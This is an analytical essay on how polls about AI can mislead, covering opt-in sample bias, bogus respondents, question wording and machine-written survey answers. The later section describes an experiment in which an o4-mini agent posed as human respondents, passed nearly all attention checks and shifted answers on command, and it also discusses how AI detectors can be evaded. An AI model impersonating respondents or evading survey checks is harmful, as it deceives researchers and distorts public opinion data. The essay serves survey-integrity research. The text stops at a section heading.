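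Suppose that in every combination of age and sex, 30% of people are enthusiasts, and that 20% of enthusiasts and 65% of everyone else worry about AI. The true share of worried people is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 51.5%. If enthusiasts are twice as likely as others to join a volunteer panel, they make up 0.60/(0.60 + 0.70), or 46%, of its members, and about 44% of the panel is worried. Meeting quotas for age and sex exactly would not change that figure, because enthusiasts are overrepresented to the same degree in every group.

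Weighting by enthusiasm itself would solve the problem if the analyst knew how common enthusiasm is in the population. Pew comes closer than most by weighting on how often people use the internet, using a separate reference survey as the benchmark, but frequent internet users can still strongly like or dislike AI.

Pauketat and colleagues tested how much of the difference between their samples came from measured characteristics. Their method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, splits the gap between two averages into a part that follows from the make-up of the samples and a remainder:

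**gap = Σ b × (difference in average characteristic) + remainder**

Here b is how strongly a characteristic, such as age or exposure to AI, is associated with the attitude, and the sum runs over all the characteristics in the model. The characteristics accounted for 4.3% of the gap in moral concern about AI. For perceived threat they accounted for −40%, meaning that they predicted a gap in the opposite direction. The census-matched sample scored 4.72 on that measure and the Prolific sample 4.47, a gap of 0.25. By the model's estimate, adjusting the Prolific sample to match the other on the measured characteristics would have widened the gap to about 0.35. The researchers had asked about exposure to AI and experience with it, so the samples differ in some subtler way.

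### Respondents who are only after the reward

Besides volunteers who like technology and answer sincerely, opt-in panels attract bogus respondents, who can join as many surveys as they like. The pay is small (Langer calculated 67 cents for five minutes from one company's suggested rate), so they have to complete many surveys quickly to make it worthwhile. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's vice president of methods, explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that members of its panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average.

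In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 people from an online marketplace for survey respondents and tried three ways of screening them (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

The simplest method used four trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly "no". Of the respondents, 6% said they used a made-up social network called Fizzypress, 9% said they had received money in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a particular class of icebreaker. The method classified anyone who answered "yes" to at least one question as bogus, which was 18% of the sample.

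A commercial prescreening system asked people a few questions before the survey and checked their devices and locations. Nearly half failed, most often because of a poor written answer. The third method, common among campaign pollsters, kept only people whose name and address matched a national file of registered voters.

| Screening | Share removed | Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | Problematic written answers | Average effect of answer order | Reported 2024 vote |
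|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points | Harris +3 |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points | Harris +6 |
| Voter-file match | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 9 points | Harris +7 |

The "yes" column counts people who habitually agree. Many of the 15 questions asked about uncommon experiences, so hardly anyone answering truthfully would say "yes" to ten. Trap questions removed almost all of these people, but partly because people fail the traps by answering "yes". The effect of answer order is a more independent test, because attentive people should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list, while careless people favour the top. Trap questions cut that effect by more than half.

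Matching respondents to the voter file made matters worse because it removed honest people who were guarding their privacy. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of them habitually answered yes, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them. Some bogus respondents, meanwhile, gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

The last column shows errors cancelling out. Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by about two points. The unscreened sample showed a tie, which was closer than any cleaned version, because bogus respondents who mostly claimed to have voted for Trump offset an excess of sincere Harris supporters. Mercer thinks bogus respondents tend to name the winner, because in an earlier study of the 2020 election they overwhelmingly claimed to have voted for Biden. Cleaning the data still makes sense because the errors may not cancel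 out next time.

Mercer could not count the bogus respondents that each method missed or the honest ones it removed, so neither 18% nor 48% measures the true share of bogus respondents. A small share of the written answers seemed to be AI-generated, and this problem may have grown since.

Companies that supply survey respondents can also commit fraud. US prosecutors have charged eight people over $10 million of fabricated survey data. They say leaders of the sample company Op4G, later called Slice, had workers known as "ants" pose as genuine respondents between 2014 and 2024. At least three defendants have pleaded guilty, according to Langer.

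### Which findings about AI are most at risk

Claims about young adults and Hispanic adults need the most caution. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that opt-in samples in the 2023 benchmark study were off by an average of 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over. The errors are larger because bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, not because people in these groups are less honest. Bogus respondents may choose these groups because researchers are looking for them, or because recent birth years come first in a drop-down menu. Weighting can't correct the errors because it relies on the ages and ethnicities that people report.

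Pew's probability panel found a 13-point rise in young adults' concern about AI between 2023 and 2026. An opt-in poll with an error of 11 points in that age group could miss most of a change that size, or show one that never happened. YouGov had to disown a finding of this kind and apologise after two surveys for the Bible Society appeared to show young people in Britain returning to church. YouGov had failed to apply some of its checks properly, and the groups behind the finding contained fraudulent respondents. The Bible Society had no access to the checks and had relied on YouGov's assurances.

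Estimates of rare opinions and behaviours are just as vulnerable to careless or false answers. According to official data, 0.1% of US adults received three or four of a set of government benefits in one year, but 6% to 9% of the opt-in respondents claimed to have done so. Many striking findings about AI concern rare opinions or behaviours, such as thinking that a chatbot is conscious or using one as a romantic partner. In Pauketat and colleagues' study, 17% of the census-matched sample said that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11% on Prolific. If 7% of the census-matched sample had said "yes" to everything and 11% of the rest had sincerely agreed, the total would also have been 17%. The true share of yes-sayers was probably smaller, because only 4% of that sample claimed to have directly witnessed someone abusing a robot. Even so, a few per cent of careless answers would account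 for much of the difference.

Opt-in polls do better when the question is broad and the respondents are all adults. Kennedy says they may closely match probability polls on presidential approval, for example, and all three opt-in samples in the benchmark study came close to the actual 2020 vote shares. They can also rank opinions correctly when their percentages are unreliable. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) compared two groups of online respondents, one from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and one that a research firm had matched to the population. Both groups ranked possible rights for AI systems and robots in a similar order, although two online samples could share the same bias. Likewise, a majority in each of Pauketat and colleagues' samples supported banning the development of sentient AI. A legislator could have learned from either sample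 which side was ahead, but the lead was 14 points in one and 32 in the other, if everyone who didn't support the ban is counted as opposed.

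## Question wording and what answers about AI mean

In 2025, a legislator deciding whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, a step known as preemption, could find polls showing a large majority on either side. TechNet, a network of technology executives that wants a single national AI policy, reported that most voters wanted one too. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly warned against preemption, reported that most voters opposed it. Much of the difference came from the questions the two groups asked.

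TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), run by the polling firm Morning Consult, asked voters to choose between a national AI policy and 50 state policies. The Institute for Family Studies instead asked about blocking states from regulating AI, first in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* and again in its *Poll* late in 2025. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for public oversight of AI, offered three options in the survey behind *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

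| Sponsor and date | Key words or options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | "single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | "block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support |
| Institute for Family Studies, late 2025 | "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support |
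| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar states from regulating; let them regulate until Congress acts; let them set their own rules | 16%, 50%, 20% |

A person can sincerely agree with both majorities if they want a national policy but do not want Congress to block the states before one exists. The three-way question separates these positions and nearly reproduces both results. Only 16% would bar the states outright, about as many as supported preemption in the Institute for Family Studies' polls. Another 50% would let the states act only until Congress does. Together the two groups make up 77% of those with an opinion, close to TechNet's figure. Some of them may still want states to be able to go further than a federal law. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against preemption, found in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) that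 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI, an answer TechNet's question did not allow.

The sponsors defend their questions. The AI Policy Institute says it pairs each option with its strongest objection and avoids "advocacy-push items". It also cites a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions word for word and got similar results. That test checks the sample but not the wording, since a slanted question can produce the same slanted answer twice. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* says the designers of a later survey worded every question as neutrally as possible. "Block states" does describe the policy accurately, but the late-2025 question also drew opposition from people who simply dislike adding unrelated measures to a military bill.

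TechNet repeatedly put to voters the argument that a patchwork of state laws would make America less competitive before they gave the answer that its president, Linda Moore, quotes. She presents that answer as the reasoned judgement of voters who think this. In its summary, TechNet also reported that 68% thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question had said "national security standards", which makes the statement much easier to agree with.

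### Agreement, uncertainty and order

Many AI polls show people a statement and ask whether they agree. Some respondents are bogus and say "yes" to everything, while some sincere ones agree because the statement sounds reasonable or because disagreeing feels rude. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found in a 2023 survey that 92% agreed that AI requires careful management (*Increasing Consensus AI Requires Careful Management*). Hardly anyone favours careless management, so the figure is little help in working out which rules people would accept.

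A pollster can measure acquiescence by showing half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share a of people agree with anything and everyone else answers sincerely, with a share p of them believing the statement. Agreement with the statement is then a + (1 − a)p, and agreement with its opposite is a + (1 − a)(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

**agreement with the statement + agreement with its opposite = 1 + a**

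If 60% of people agree with a statement and 55% agree with its opposite, then 15% agree with whichever statement they are given. This calculation assumes that nobody answers "don't know".

Two polls on federal preemption of state AI laws tested nearly opposite statements. TechNet found 64% agreement that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country. Common Sense Media found 81% agreement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The figures add up to 145%, but the statements are not exact opposites, so the extra 45 points do not measure acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says). Still, campaigners on both sides could quote a majority.

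Leaving out a "not sure" option can also create majorities. TechNet's question asking voters to choose between national and state policies had no such option, although 16% to 22% of the same voters chose "don't know" on its agree/disagree statements. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people say they are not sure on some of Pew's AI questions. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, 54% said they didn't know enough to say, 37% said no and 5% said yes.

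Whether a survey finds a majority can depend on how the analyst treats people who have never heard of AI or don't know. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used interviews with 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those who gave a verdict, 57% chose "good". Among everyone interviewed, including those who had never heard of AI or didn't know, 47% did.

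TechNet's questionnaire also shows an order effect. Voters answered a question about a national policy, read a series of statements, nearly all in favour of one, and then answered the same question again "after learning more". Support rose from 71% to 75%. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), five months earlier, it rose from 71% to 76%. Both times, TechNet headlined the figure from after the statements. The rise is modest for so much persuasion, but it probably understates the influence of question order. Before voters were first asked about the policy, they had already answered one question about China winning the AI race and another about why a national standard matters. A fair test would ask a random half of the sample about the policy before showing them any of these other questions or statements.

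### Support for a pause

A question's preamble can lead respondents by presenting only one side. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months on some AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It gave no opposing view, and 69% supported a pause.

The company then tested its wording by splitting a new sample into three groups. Support was 58% with no preamble, 61% with a preamble arguing for a pause, and 60% with one giving both sides' arguments. Opposition ranged from 19% to 23%, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran a similar survey. The one-sided preamble added only about three points. Support had been 69% with the same preamble in the first poll, so the sample or the timing seems to have mattered more than the preamble.

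Later polls found similar support. In 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The institute had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

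The alternatives a poll offers affect the results far more than the preamble does. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from allowing data centres without AI rules to allowing them with AI rules. Many people who say "yes" to a pause may therefore want the government to do something about AI, and would prefer a milder measure if the pollster offered one.

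Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the wording favored the standards. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. Respondents also preferred the standards to a ban, which is better evidence because a ban would address the same dangers.

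Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations with randomly varied features, rather than to endorse a single proposal. Participants first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. Whether government or companies were in charge made a difference of only about three points. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of American voters, by contrast, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because the experiment measures a feature's average effect on people's choices across a proposal's other features, not how many people hold a view. Still, the experiment suggests that people care more about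 the purpose of regulation than about who runs it.

### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Two people can give the same answer about "AI" while thinking of different things. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind when they answered. Most thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others mentioned search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

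The larger difference was between people who had thought only about effects on individuals and the 36% who had also considered society. In the first group, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, but the survey can't show that. Respondents explained their answers only after giving them, and those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up job losses or surveillance.

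Still, other evidence suggests that people judge AI's effects on society separately from its effects on individuals. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that 48.6% of Americans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American.

Changing the name alone may matter less. In an earlier experiment, GovAI asked random groups whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, and found no difference in the answers. But almost everyone agrees that they should be, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

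People who agree about AI's overall effect can have different reasons. Flanders and Nungsari grouped their respondents into eleven profiles by values and social position, without using their views on AI. Between 49% and 62% of each profile thought AI was good for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest overall predictor of respondents' views, but the role of other values varied by profile. Secular thinking was associated with a favourable view of AI in one profile and, less certainly, with an unfavourable view in another. The profile boundaries shifted when the researchers changed their grouping method, so the details are tentative. The study did not vary question wording, but its results are a reason not to infer someone's policy preferences from whether they call AI good or bad.

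### Opinions formed during the survey

Some people have no settled view of AI when a pollster asks for one. Rethink Priorities warned that questions about an AI pause might elicit "pseudo-opinions", because the subject is complicated and was probably new to most respondents. Such answers can be sincere but still change as soon as people learn more.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like descriptions of AI have this effect. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed answers from 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version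 referred to "the mechanisms behind them". People answered questions about AI before and after reading.

The human-like language made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A fifth group read articles about severe dangers from AI, and its views of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. That group also lost confidence in safety testing, although the questions on testing differed before and after, which may explain part of the change. Its views on humans losing control of AI did not clearly change.

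The subject of a text therefore seems to matter more than whether its language is human-like, at least after one sitting. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) likewise found that a positive message about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation. A pollster who introduces a policy question with a few facts can shift the answers by choosing which facts to include.

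One response is to inform people openly and evenly, as the Program for Public Consultation (2025) does by giving respondents background and arguments for and against each AI policy. This measures what people would think after a short briefing, which may be more useful for choosing a policy but is a poor guide to current opinion.

### What survives a change of wording

Max Roser compared five American surveys about AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), published by Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, so differences in who volunteered to respond explain less of the variation between them than between most AI polls. More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the size of the gap varied widely. The table shows results from three of the organisations Roser included. The Quinnipiac University figures come from *The Age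 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center figures come from *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which reports an earlier round of the survey than the one Roser used.

| Survey in 2026 | Subject | Negative | Positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 43 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% | 25 points |
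| Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 21 points |

Part of this variation comes from whether a poll offers a middle answer. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", and 37% picked it. Quinnipiac's negative share was three points higher than Pew's, but its positive share was 25 points higher. Many people with mixed feelings may lean positive when a pollster makes them choose. The questions also differ in substance, since someone can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

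Roser's title goes too far, because questions about people's own use of AI can produce the opposite result. In TechNet's November poll, 55% were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives and 37% were not. The online sample and the wording, which mentioned only a positive impact, may both have raised the 55% figure. Negative views don't outnumber positive ones worldwide either. In a Gallup poll, positive feelings were more common in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

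### Holding a view and voting on it

Even when a large majority supports regulating AI, many of those people may not care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that AI would become a key issue in that year's elections, and cited polls showing strong support for regulation. Those polls measured whether people supported regulation, but not how AI ranked against other issues.

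Asking directly about importance doesn't solve this. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, 37% called AI regulation extremely important and another 37% somewhat important, but people can say the same about many other issues. In the institute's 2026 survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a prediction rather than a statement of their own priorities.

Questions about how an issue would affect a vote have a similar weakness. Common Sense Media found that 52% said they were less likely to support a budget bill because it would block state AI laws. Some may have already opposed the bill and used the question to say so again. A better test is to ask people, before mentioning AI, what will decide their vote.

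A politician can gain votes by taking the less popular side. In the Institute for Family Studies' second poll, 57% of voters opposed preemption and 19% supported it. If 2% of opponents and 10% of supporters would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who backed preemption would lose about 1.1% of the electorate and gain 1.9%.

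## Survey answers written by machines

People who take online surveys can now have a language model write some or all of their answers. Discussions of this often confuse three situations. In the first, a person uses a chatbot to write or polish an answer. In the second, an AI agent (here, a program that can operate a web page by itself) completes a whole survey after somebody gives it the link. The third and most worrying possibility is that agents hold accounts on a survey panel, receive invitations like any other member and answer survey after survey without the panel company noticing.

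*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and criticizes much of the research for blurring it. The criticism is fair, because evidence of one situation reveals little about the others. A chatbot-assisted answer can also be sincere, for example when someone uses a chatbot to translate their real opinion.

### What one synthetic respondent could do

The alarm began with an experiment in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a synthetic respondent on OpenAI's language model o4-mini. For each run, the program drew a random demographic profile in line with census figures, then instructed the model to answer as that person and stay consistent with its earlier answers.

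Westwood gave 300 of these profiles 20 attention checks each, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as visiting the moon, so trap questions that catch people who say "yes" to everything would not have caught it. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

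Adding a single instruction changed the AI agent's answers. When asked to name America's main military rival, the agent said China in 86% of runs. After Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative toward China, the share fell to 12%, and nearly all the other answers named Russia. An instruction to favour the Republicans raised the Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38% to 97%, and an instruction to favour the Democrats cut it to 1%. The mix of party affiliations the agent reported stayed about the same, so an analyst checking the sample's make-up would have seen nothing odd.

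Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. If every false respondent backs the trailing candidate, the number needed is just over the lead multiplied by the sample size. In a poll of 1,600 people, 10 false respondents can overturn a lead of 0.6 points, and 52 can overturn a lead of just over 3 points.

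Fifty-two paid humans would do the same damage. The number is that small only because the polls were close, and polls about AI often aren't. In Pew's latest survey, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 43 points higher than the share more excited than concerned. Erasing that lead in a poll of 1,600 would take 688 false respondents.

Westwood's agent never joined a commercial panel. Westwood acknowledges that to distort a real poll, an attacker would have to open panel accounts and get them selected for the right survey. Westwood also generated most of the answers without using the part of the program that enters them on a web page. The 99.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent could pass checks on how a respondent types or moves through a survey, although Westwood did demonstrate the full process on a page built with Qualtrics, a common survey tool. The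 experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether real people with the same profiles would have given similar answers.

Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) overstated the study's findings, saying that Westwood "tested every AI detection method currently in use" and that all of them failed. The paper supports the narrower claim that the agent got past nearly all of the checks Westwood tried, most of which relied on the content of its answers.

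### How many people use chatbots to answer

The most widely repeated figure comes from Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025). According to NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), they found that 34% of active survey takers in a sample from Prolific had used language models to help with open-ended questions, which ask people to answer in their own words. The figure is a share of people, and many surveys consist mostly of boxes to tick, so machines did not necessarily write a third of the answers.

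In later self-reports, people describe lighter use of AI. *Hybrid Panels* asked people on Prolific whether they already used AI in their work there. Of those asked, 73% said they didn't, and the rest said they used it for minor language changes.

Self-reports are weak evidence because people may hide their use of AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying, pasting and typing while people answered a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. None of their 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, but five probably had, judging by the recordings. The researchers flagged people who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, they identified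 84% from the same signs and people's own admissions.

The Prolific figure comes from only 50 people, but a larger study produced a similar one. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with the text those participants submitted. About 9% submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this. Some may have had help from another person instead of a chatbot.

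A figure of 45% has also circulated, but it measures copying and pasting rather than chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, in which 45% of participants copied text, pasted text or did both on a page with one open-ended question. Some had clearly used a chatbot, including one whose answer began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy a question to look up a word, or paste in an answer they drafted in another program. Xu and Malkin saw at least one copy or paste in 31% of responses and did not treat a single one as suspicious.

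The Max Planck group itself contributed to the confusion. The preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), said that up to 45% of submissions were "evidently LLM-mediated", while the published article says only that copying and pasting suggests potential cases of LLM use. Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026) nevertheless said the group estimated that up to 45% of responses were pasted from a language model's output. In the group's main study, which blocked pasting and added other safeguards, only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

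### How many agents are in the panels

The largest count of AI agents among survey respondents is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (April 2026), which Prolific funded. It covers 5,200 respondents recruited in 13 ways from 10 platforms. The researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% of those from any other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked like old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real AI agents that took the same survey beat the human average on most measures of quality.

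These results depend on the accuracy of the detector, which Prolific built. In a pilot test, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. With no errors in about 125 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.4%. More importantly, the AI surveys came from four well-known chatbots and one agent that Prolific made. An agent that an outsider designed to evade the detector could evade it more often.

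A more recent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), used tests that other researchers can inspect. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a variety of AI agents. They kept the five that people almost never failed and agents often did, including checks of typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a machine would read. They counted failing any one of the five as a sign of AI. By that rule, 2.4% of the people failed, as did every agent working without human help except one built with full knowledge of the tests.

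They then ran the survey on seven platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 8.6% in Verasight's panel, 19.6% in a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. These rates include some humans who failed by accident. If a share d of agents and a share f of humans fail the tests, and ε is the share of respondents who are agents, then the observed failure rate r is:

**r = εd + (1 − ε)f, which gives ε = (r − f)/(d − f)**

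If 2.4% of humans and all agents fail the tests, agents would make up 3.7% of respondents on Prolific and about 40% on Mechanical Turk. Both estimates are probably too high, because the people in the comparison group took the survey in front of a research assistant, while people at home may look up an answer or paste one in. If 6% of humans at home fail, the estimate for Prolific drops to zero. On the other hand, agents can fail less often when a human steps in to help, which would raise the estimates. With such help, one commercial agent failed only two-thirds of the time.

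| Evidence | What it counts | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, reported by NORC | People who say they have used AI for open-ended answers | 34% | – |
| *Hybrid Panels* | People who say they use AI in their work on the site | 27% | – |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | People whose keystrokes don't account for their text | 9% | – |
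| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted repeatedly or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People or agents failing at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Responses flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The studies' results differ mostly because they count different things. All three studies that covered Mechanical Turk found it far worse than Prolific. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the service at the end of July 2026.

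When anyone can join a survey through a public link, researchers collect responses without a company in between. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian foot-care survey that expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A government that posts a questionnaire about AI on its website could run the same risk.

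### The dispute over contamination

Westwood has since argued that the problem already exists. In a 2026 audit of one platform, Westwood and Samuel Frederick used typing speed and pasting to identify AI, and described contamination in their title as "real and substantial". But a person with a chatbot open in another window can also paste answers, so the audit is better evidence of chatbot-assisted answers than of AI agents.

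Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it is given. Remaining in a survey panel is harder, they argue, because companies such as Prolific track each member's devices and behaviour over time. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey platform CloudResearch, made a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, comparing the difference to that between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault. Rothschild and colleagues also think the rate in the 2026 audit is inflated, because nothing indicates that Westwood and Frederick used established methods of discouraging chatbot use before measuring it.

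Many of these critics have money or reputation at stake. Five people signed the reply. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and led the study it funded, David Rothschild used to advise Prolific, and a third signatory works at NORC, which sells access to a rival kind of panel. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the five then posted it themselves. Litman's company sells the kind of detection that Litman says is almost 100% accurate, yet 10.8% of respondents on one of its services failed Zhang and colleagues' tests.

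Each side also complains that the other is withholding materials. Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, but held back the scripts that submit them to a survey, to prevent misuse. Rothschild and colleagues are therefore only partly right that Westwood withholds the code, which they say prevents anyone from checking the central claims. The complaint is stronger against the 2026 audit, which according to the reply came without its questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to join the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify its results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

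Zhang and colleagues' results support the critics' view of how common agents are, at least on the better platforms. They gave commercial agents an expanded version of Westwood's instructions, and their tests caught every agent that worked without human help. But the tests also caught far more respondents on some panels than the Prolific study did. Westwood has conceded that people rushing through surveys for the reward are probably still the most common kind of fraud. Neither side has shown what happens when someone tries to keep a group of agents in a working panel for months, the experiment Rothschild and colleagues ask for.

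### What machine answers do to measured attitudes about AI

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on one attitude to AI by asking respondents, at the end of their survey, how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed the AI tests and 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk the overall average was 2.33, much higher than the 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average dropped to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

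So machine-written answers made the public look more tolerant of AI than it was. That is easy to explain on this question, because a person who cheats with a chatbot will naturally say that doing so is fine. This finding doesn't show which way machine-written answers would shift responses to a question about regulating AI or pausing its development.

In Xu and Malkin's data, suspected chatbot users were more comfortable than others with a drone capturing their image in private spaces, and less likely to support strict rules on data. If the same pattern held for questions about AI, contaminated polls would understate support for regulation. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison may mostly reflect differences between the two platforms. Suspected users also did worse on a simple reading question that chatbots answer easily (67% correct, compared with 91%),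 which suggests that many of them answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without much thought.

The effect on open-ended answers is clearer. Suspected chatbot answers in that study contained a median of four themes, compared with one in other answers. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people what worries them about AI, 10 of them paste in a chatbot's list of four worries, and the other 90 each name one. The chatbot answers supply 40 of the 130 worries, or 31%, from 10% of the respondents. Chatbot answers also resemble one another more than people's do, so the extra mentions would go to the same few worries.

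Agents may also distort experiments on how messages change opinion. Westwood gave the agent a well-known experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. It correctly identified the direction of the effect the researchers expected in at least 84% of runs, and the gap between its answers about the two kinds of state was 24 percentage points larger than in a study of human participants. Agents in an experiment on warnings about AI might likewise produce the effect the researcher hoped to find.

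Deleting every suspicious response can also introduce error. People who use chatbots to answer surveys probably like AI more than the average person does, and some of them give their real opinions. Suppose 10% of a sample used a chatbot only to polish their writing, and 60% of them welcome AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. The correct figure for the sample is 33%, but an analyst who removes the chatbot users will report 30%. In a survey about AI, it may be better to keep these people's multiple-choice answers and discard only their written answers.

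### Asking, blocking and detecting

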